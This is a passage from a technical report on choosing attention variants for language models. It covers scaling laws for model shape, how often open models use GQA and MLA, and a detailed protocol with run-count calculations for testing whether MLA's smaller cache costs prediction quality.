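Bian, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture*, take a different approach. They keep the parameter count and the number of layers fixed and vary the width D and the ratio r of feed-forward parameters to attention parameters. An earlier scaling law of this kind, in *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025), rested on just over 60 models of 80 to 339 million parameters. Bian and colleagues trained more than 200 models with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, and fitted

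L = [a₀ + a₁ log(D/√N) + a₂ √N/D] × [b₀ + b₁ log r + b₂/r] × L_best

where L_best is the lowest loss for that size and amount of training. Each bracket describes a U-shaped curve, so both the width and the ratio have a best value.

Bian and colleagues left the degree of key-value sharing out of the law because its effect on loss fluctuated too much. The smooth curves in the other study don't necessarily contradict this, because the two studies matched models differently. Bian and colleagues held the total number of query and key-value heads constant, so more sharing also meant more query heads, and the two changes affect loss in opposite directions. They recommend using the law to choose the width and the ratio, then trying the few possible degrees of sharing one by one.

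The table compares three of their designs with about 1 billion parameters. Speeds are in tokens per second on an Nvidia H200 serving 128 texts at once.

| Design | Width | Feed-forward to attention | Query heads per key-value head | Loss | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same shape as Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 4.8 | 4 | 2.803 | 9,306 |
| Lowest predicted loss | 2,560 | 1.07 | 4 | 2.782 | 6,218 |
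| Fast at equal loss | 2,560 | 3.6 | 9 | 2.804 | 11,283 |

The design with the lowest loss was a third slower than the Llama shape. The fast design, with more than twice as much sharing, kept the same loss and was 21% faster. At 3 billion parameters, its lead over the Llama shape reached 42% on an A100 with 64 texts. On an H200 with 16 texts and different serving software, it was 2% slower.

The predicted best shape also depended on the size of the models used to fit the law. When Bian and colleagues fitted it to models of 80 million to 1 billion parameters and applied it at 3 billion, they got a design with a loss of 2.619. Fitting it only to the 1-billion-parameter models gave a different shape with a loss of 2.606. They conclude that it can be better to fit such a law to models about a third of the target size than to include much smaller ones. They trained all their models on sequences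 of 2,048 tokens, so the study provides no evidence about how the recommended degrees of sharing affect recall in long texts.

### What open models use

In late 2026, Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* counted the attention mechanisms in 138 entries of his online gallery of language models, nearly all of which have published weights.

| Main form of attention | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
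| GQA family, including MQA | 96 | 70% |
| MLA family | 36 | 26% |
| MHA | 4 | 3% |

Of the other two entries, one is a recurrent model without attention and the other uses a form of tensor product attention. The gallery's entries for DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5, which use MLA, and for Mellum2, which uses GQA, match the developers' reports. But Raschka counts entries, not independent designs, and the gallery includes models as old as GPT-2, from 2019.

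Both main families include models with over a trillion parameters: Amazon's Ergo, in the GQA family, has 1.1 trillion, and LongCat-2.5, which uses MLA, has 1.6 trillion. GQA is far more common among small models. The smallest MLA model in the gallery with a stated size has 16 billion parameters, but the gallery leaves out some smaller ones, such as Youtu-LLM.

Models with the same label can also differ greatly. A third of the entries mix full attention with sliding windows or other local layers, and 23 include linear attention or similar recurrent layers, so "GQA" or "MLA" may describe only a minority of a model's layers. Even within the Qwen3 family, according to Bian and colleagues, each key-value head serves two query heads in the 0.6-billion-parameter model and eight in the 32-billion-parameter one.

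### Why adoption is weak evidence about quality

Developers choose an attention variant for many reasons besides its loss, including the hardware that will serve the model. Even if a latent cache and GQA predict equally well, a company that serves its model on single H800s has good reason to prefer the latent cache, while one that divides the heads among eight H20-3es has good reason to prefer GQA.

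Existing software also affects which variant a team chooses. Raschka describes MLA as more complicated than GQA to implement and serve. A small team might choose GQA for that reason alone, without testing MLA.

The counts are weaker evidence than they look because some models copy others. The DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and Ling series account for 22 of the 36 MLA entries, and many of these are successive versions that probably kept the previous version's attention. Raschka notes that a second wave of MLA adoption followed once DeepSeek's models became well known, and that Kimi K2 kept DeepSeek's recipe and scaled it up.

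Switches between variants are somewhat better evidence, because the developers already had a working alternative. The GLM series, Tencent's Hy series and Mistral's Small series all moved from GQA to MLA, and no series in the gallery moved the other way. But these developers may have switched more to handle long texts than to lower loss. Thirteen of the 14 entries with DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which attends to only a selected part of the earlier text, also use MLA, and DeepSeek built the method on MLA's compressed cache. GLM-5 uses both MLA and DeepSeek Sparse Attention, although GQA-8 had a slightly higher average score than MLA in Zhipu's own tests.

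## How to design an experiment that tests a trade-off

Because other companies' choices are weak evidence, a developer deciding between two attention variants usually needs to run an experiment. It has to measure how much a smaller cache reduces prediction quality in models the developer can afford to train, and indicate whether the result will hold in the much larger model they plan to build. Researchers have measured how often small runs lead to the right decision, but mainly for choosing training data.

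### How often small runs pick the right winner

Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained models on 25 text collections at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. All the models trained on 100 tokens per parameter. For each of the 300 possible pairs of collections, the group checked whether the small models picked the same winner as the 1-billion-parameter models. They judged the large models by average accuracy on ten question-answering benchmarks, over three seeds. Their main measure is

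decision accuracy = pairs with the same winner at both sizes / all pairs

Models with 150 million parameters got about 80% of the pairs right, compared with 50% for guessing. Each model needed about 2% of the compute of a large run.

The group also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several small sizes and extrapolating. None led to better decisions than ranking the collections at a single size with the same compute. This is surprising, because a ranking at one size can't predict a crossover, and the group often saw trends cross. Extrapolation probably adds about as much error as it removes.

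Decision accuracy also depends on the benchmark. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) define a benchmark's signal as the largest difference between any two models' scores, and its noise as the standard deviation of the score over the last few checkpoints of a run. Both are divided by the mean score. The ratio of signal to noise explained 63% of the variation in decision accuracy between benchmarks, while signal and noise each explained little alone.

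Two changes that need little extra compute made small models better predictors. Averaging the scores of several final checkpoints, for both the small and the large models, raised decision accuracy on the average of 30 benchmarks from 68.9% to 71.3%. In a separate test, replacing scores such as accuracy with bits per byte, which measures how much probability a model gives to the correct answer, raised decision accuracy from 77.0% to 83.7%. The gain was largest on tasks that small models can hardly do. On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, it rose from 46% to 77%, because models that solve almost no problems can still differ in how much probability they give to the right answers.

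These figures probably overstate how reliable small runs are for attention variants. Many of the 25 text collections differ a lot, which makes those pairs easy to rank, while the loss gaps between attention variants are often below 0.01. Changing the text collection also doesn't change the model's shape, so it can't change the degree of compression from one size to the next.

Training settings affect even the ranking of data recipes. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports that small models trained at very low learning rates ranked data recipes much as the large models did, with correlations above 0.92. At standard learning rates, choosing the recipes that did best on small models could increase loss by more than 0.25. A very low rate is not a reliable way to compare attention variants, because it could suit one of them better than the other.

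No published study seems to measure decision accuracy for language-model architectures, but we can calculate a rough value from existing ladders. Zadouri and colleagues trained five variants (MHA, GQA-4, MLA, GTA-4 and GLA-2) at four sizes, which gives ten pairs of variants to compare by perplexity on FineWeb-Edu.

| Size of the small models | Pairs in the same order as at 1.471B |
|---|---|
| 183M | 4 of 10 |
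| 433M | 6 of 10 |
| 876M | 9 of 10 |

In every row, four of the correct pairs come from MHA ranking last. Many of the gaps are small enough to be noise, so the low counts are partly due to luck. But in the code models of Athiwaratkun and colleagues, all three pairs of MHA, GQA and MQA kept their order at every size. Decision accuracy for attention could therefore range from useless to perfect, depending on gap size and the recipe.

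Another reason for caution is that, in *Predictable Scaling* (2026), the best way to shrink a recommendation model for testing was different for each of four architectures.

### The protocol

*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways an experiment like this can fail. The estimate may be too noisy, the difference may have another cause, the result may not carry over to the large model, or the researchers may have measured the wrong thing. Each step below guards against at least one of these errors.

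1. **State the question as a quantity.** It can be the loss gap at equal cache size or the cache saved at equal loss. "Is MLA better than GQA?" is too vague, because a developer could answer yes or no from the same runs by choosing the measure afterwards.

2. **Choose a matching rule and report a second one.** Equal layer parameters and equal training tokens make a good main rule, with equal cache or equal serving cost as the second. Without a main rule, the attention variant can get credit for parameters elsewhere in the network. The second rule reveals whether the winner depends on the first, as it did in Shazeer's original comparison of MHA and MQA.

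3. **Scale both variants by constant ratios.** Keep the number of query heads per key-value head the same at every size, and keep MLA's latent at the same fraction of the model's width. Otherwise heavier compression can look like an effect of scale. Qiao and colleagues used two key-value heads at every size, so the number of query heads sharing each one rose from 3 in their smallest full-attention model to 10 in their largest. A constant group count tests whether a fixed cache per layer is enough for larger and larger models. That is worth knowing if the developer plans to deploy such a series, but it is a different question.

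4. **Add a test of the skill most at risk.** For a compressed cache this is recall over long texts, which can get much worse while the average loss hardly moves. A continuous measure, such as the loss on tokens that depend on distant text, is usually less noisy than a benchmark score.

5. **Write down what would count as a reversal before training anything.** If two variants are equally good and only noise separates them, the gap has the same sign at all four sizes of a ladder just one time in eight. The other seven times, a developer who looks for a change of sign will find one.

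6. **Tune the learning rate of every variant at every size, with the same number of trials.** This keeps a poor setting from looking like a poor design. Unequal searches add a bias of their own: the best of six equally good runs beats the best of two by about 0.7 standard deviations on average, through luck alone. The best trial of any search is partly lucky, so the developer should rerun the winning setting with new seeds and compare only those runs.

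7. **Pair the runs on data order.** Both models in a pair see the same batches in the same sequence, which removes some of the noise from their difference. Their starting weights can't match completely, because the matrices have different shapes. Every run should also complete its learning-rate schedule.

8. **Fit the gap itself, not two separate loss curves.** Errors in two fitted curves can be larger than the difference between them.

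9. **Hold out the largest size and predict its gap before training it.** A curve that passes through its own data may still forecast badly. König and colleagues point out that small models alone can't establish whether a result carries over to larger ones.

A formula that predicts the best learning rate is a good place to start a search, but it can't replace one. Poolside fitted such a formula to a sweep of four model sizes, six learning rates and five training lengths, which took up to 120 runs for one design. Wang and colleagues fitted similar formulas to two architectures, and the predicted rates differed from the best measured ones by 35% and 23% on average. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter model for much longer than the models in the fit, the best rate was about 3.6 times the prediction.

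The same work shows why the gap needs its own fit. Wang and colleagues fitted a full scaling law to each architecture and used it to predict the loss of larger runs, with up to ten times as much compute. Every prediction was within 0.5% of the measured loss, which is excellent for one model. But the predictions were too high for one architecture and too low for the other. For the largest run of each, the errors were 0.008 and 0.012, so a gap calculated from those two predictions would be wrong by 0.02, which is more than most of the gaps between attention variants.

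Even the most accurate general law in *Skaling* (2026) was off by an average of 0.60% on the runs that used the most compute, which is 0.015 at a loss of 2.5. If a developer instead fits a line to the measured gap between paired runs, the parts of the loss common to both variants cancel, and the fit needs two parameters rather than six or more.

### How many runs

Suppose a developer wants to detect a difference δ between two variants, and repeated runs of one design vary with standard deviation σ. The number of runs per variant is approximately

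n = 2 × (2.8 × σ / δ)²

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a two-sided test at 5% significance, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The factor of two is there because both variants contribute noise.

Poolside's reruns give σ = 0.0026 for an average of ten benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 1. To detect a difference of 0.005, or half a percentage point, a developer needs

n = 2 × (2.8 × 0.0026 / 0.005)² = 4.24

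and therefore five runs per variant, or ten in total. Halving the difference quadruples the number.

| Difference to detect | Result of the formula | Runs per variant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 1.06 | 2 |
| 0.005 | 4.24 | 5 |
| 0.0025 | 16.96 | 17 |
| 0.00125 | 67.8 | 68 |

The formula treats σ as known. If the developer has to estimate it from the same runs, five runs per variant give only about a 76% chance of detecting the difference, and six give about 85%. The uncertainty in Poolside's estimate matters even more, because across the plausible range for σ, 0.0016 to 0.0075, the number of runs needed per variant could be anywhere from 2 to 36. It is therefore worth rerunning the baseline a few times at the intended size before fixing the budget.

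Comparing variants by loss usually takes fewer runs than comparing them by benchmark scores. If the standard deviation of loss between runs is 0.001, the upper limit that Hu and colleagues measured, four runs per variant are enough to detect a gap of 0.002.

Pairing reduces the number further if the paired runs share some of their luck. With a correlation ρ between the two results in a pair, the formula becomes

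n = 2 × (1 − ρ) × (2.8 × σ / δ)²

A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the runs needed per variant from five to three. A developer can't assume that value in advance, because the correlation depends on how much of the noise comes from the data order and how much from the starting weights.

A developer choosing benchmarks can identify noisy ones with little extra compute by measuring how much scores vary among the last checkpoints of a single run. Heineman and colleagues trained ten models with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks that varied a lot among the last checkpoints of a single run also varied a lot between runs (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). However, the checkpoints of one run are not independent repetitions, so they don't count towards n.

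### More sizes, more seeds or one larger run

Researchers disagree about how to divide a fixed amount of compute. Lourie and colleagues favour many well-tuned small runs. At a constant ratio of tokens to parameters, one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million or 1,024 with 34 million. They argue that scaling laws look unreliable in small models mainly because researchers tune those models too little. With 4 randomly chosen settings per size, their own models showed no scaling law. With 64, the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

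Small models are also harder to tune than large ones. In the same work, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A developer should therefore search settings most widely at the smallest sizes, where runs take the least compute. Lourie and colleagues prefer a few widely spaced sizes to many close together, and they show that errors at the ends of the range distort an extrapolation more than errors in the middle.

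Allen-Zhu draws the opposite lesson about small runs on web text. Allen-Zhu prefers synthetic tasks and much longer runs, which revealed the benefit of Canon layers. Each 8-billion-parameter run cost about $100,000, so Allen-Zhu trained each design at its two or three best learning rates instead of repeating runs with different random seeds.

That choice can still give strong evidence about which design is better. In all four comparisons of transformers with and without Canon layers, both runs with Canon layers had higher benchmark averages than both runs without them. If the designs were equally good and the learning rate made no difference, this would happen one time in six in each comparison, and about one time in 1,300 in all four. However, a sweep mixes the effect of the learning rate with seed noise, so it doesn't give a clean estimate of either.

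Much of the disagreement comes from what each side measures. Lourie and colleagues compare losses, which have little enough noise that small runs can separate designs. They justify this by arguing that, on fixed training data, models with equal loss have equal abilities whatever their architecture. Allen-Zhu looks at benchmarks and recall, where small runs give noisy results or score no better than guessing.

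The small-run strategy assumes that loss reflects a model's ability. For attention variants, this assumption is the strategy's weak point, because loss did not predict long-text scores well in the models Bertsch and colleagues studied.

Running more seeds also can't make up for using models that are too small, because it reduces noise but doesn't show how a trend continues beyond the largest size tested. A single large run, however, can't distinguish a real gap of 0.003 from chance. The sensible compromise is to tune widely at the smallest size, repeat the final comparison at every size, and use most of the budget for one held-out size as close to the target as possible.

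### A worked design for GQA-8 and MLA

Suppose a developer plans a model with 6.4 billion parameters in its layers, a width of 4,096, 32 layers and 32 query heads of width 128. With its usual latent of 512 numbers, MLA would cache 576 numbers per token in each layer, 72% fewer than GQA-8's 2,048. The developer would accept a loss up to 0.005 higher for this smaller cache. In the models of Zadouri and colleagues, a gap of that size corresponded to a difference of about 3% in parameter count.

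The main question is then whether MLA's loss exceeds GQA's by less than 0.005 at equal layer parameters and tokens. Differences of about this size are realistic, judging by the gaps Meng and Pan found between MLA and GQLA.

The ladder has four model sizes, each trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The run counts cover both variants, and compute is in units of 10²¹ operations.

| Layer parameters | Width | Layers and query heads | GQA groups | MLA latent | Tokens | Tuning runs | Final runs | Compute |
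|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10B | 1,024 | 8 | 2 | 128 | 2.0B | 128 | 8 | 0.2 |
| 0.34B | 1,536 | 12 | 3 | 192 | 6.8B | 32 | 8 | 0.6 |
| 0.81B | 2,048 | 16 | 4 | 256 | 16B | 16 | 8 | 1.9 |
| 2.7B | 3,072 | 24 | 6 | 384 | 54B | 6 | 8 | 12.4 |

Every GQA model has four query heads per key-value head, as GQA-8 has in the target. MLA's latent is always an eighth of the width, which also keeps the variance mismatch between its two kinds of key constant. The head width doesn't change, so the rotary key stays at 64 numbers while the rest of the cache grows with width. MLA's cache therefore falls from 38% of GQA's in the smallest models to 29% in the largest, close to the target's 28%. MLA's feed-forward layers have to be 4% to 5% narrower than GQA's to equalise the parameter counts.

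At the smallest model size, the developer tries 64 settings per variant, varying the learning rate, batch size, warm-up, weight decay and starting values. At the largest, the developer tries three learning rates per variant, around the value estimated from the smaller models. If the lowest or highest of the three works best, the developer has to continue the search before beginning the final runs.

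Three additions are comparatively cheap:

- **Equal cache:** At 0.34 billion parameters, MLA caches 256 numbers, exactly as many as a model with one key-value head. Training that model too gives the comparison under the second matching rule.
- **Longer training:** Repeating the 0.34-billion-parameter comparison with 100 tokens per parameter, after tuning again, checks for an early lead that disappears.
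- **Recall:** The developer extends the eight final models at the largest size to texts of 32,000 tokens, using 7% as many tokens as in pre-training, and then tests recall.

With these, the total is about 1.7 × 10²² operations, or about 2 × 10²² including the vocabulary and attention computations. That is roughly two fifths of the compute for one 8-billion-parameter run on a trillion tokens, so it would cost about $40,000 at Allen-Zhu's prices. The largest size accounts for about three quarters of the total.

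The choice of four final runs per variant is based on a standard deviation of 0.002 in loss. This is twice the limit that Hu and colleagues measured, to allow for variation between data seeds, since their runs all used the same one. The measured gap at each size then has a standard error of 0.0014 and a 95% interval of about ±0.0035, without counting any benefit from pairing. The experiment would detect a true gap of 0.005 about five times in six.

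Before training the largest models, the developer fits a straight line to the gap against the logarithm of size. For these three smaller sizes, least squares gives

predicted gap at 2.7B = −0.77 × gap at 0.10B + 0.45 × gap at 0.34B + 1.32 × gap at 0.81B

As an invented example, suppose MLA leads by 0.010, 0.006 and 0.003 at the three sizes. The line then predicts that GQA will lead by 0.001 at 2.7 billion parameters. The coefficients make this prediction most sensitive to errors at 0.81 billion parameters, where a mistake of 0.003 would shift it by 0.004. If the measured difference is more than about 0.005 from the prediction, a margin that allows for noise in both, the straight line has failed.

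The developer writes down the decision rule at the start:

- **Choose MLA** if the whole 95% interval for the gap at 2.7 billion parameters is below +0.005, a line through all four sizes predicts the same for 6.4 billion, and MLA passes the recall test.
- **Choose GQA-8** if the whole interval at 2.7 billion parameters is above +0.005, or if MLA fails the recall test.
- **Report a reversal** only if one variant leads at a smaller size, the other leads at 2.7 billion parameters, and both intervals exclude zero. If the variants were equally good at every size, this would happen by chance about once in 270 experiments.
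- **Call the result unresolved** in every other case.

The recall test needs a generous threshold because RULER scores varied by several points between the repeated runs of Tokui and colleagues. If the standard deviation is 5 points here, four runs per variant can reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more. MLA therefore fails if its average is more than 10 points lower. The loss on distance-dependent tokens can reveal smaller differences, but the developer would first have to find out how large an increase users would notice.

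If the straight line doesn't predict the gap at 2.7 billion parameters, the developer shouldn't use it to predict the gap at 6.4 billion. The measured gap at 2.7 billion is then the best available guide, and another pair of runs closer to 6.4 billion would help more than additional seeds at the smaller sizes.
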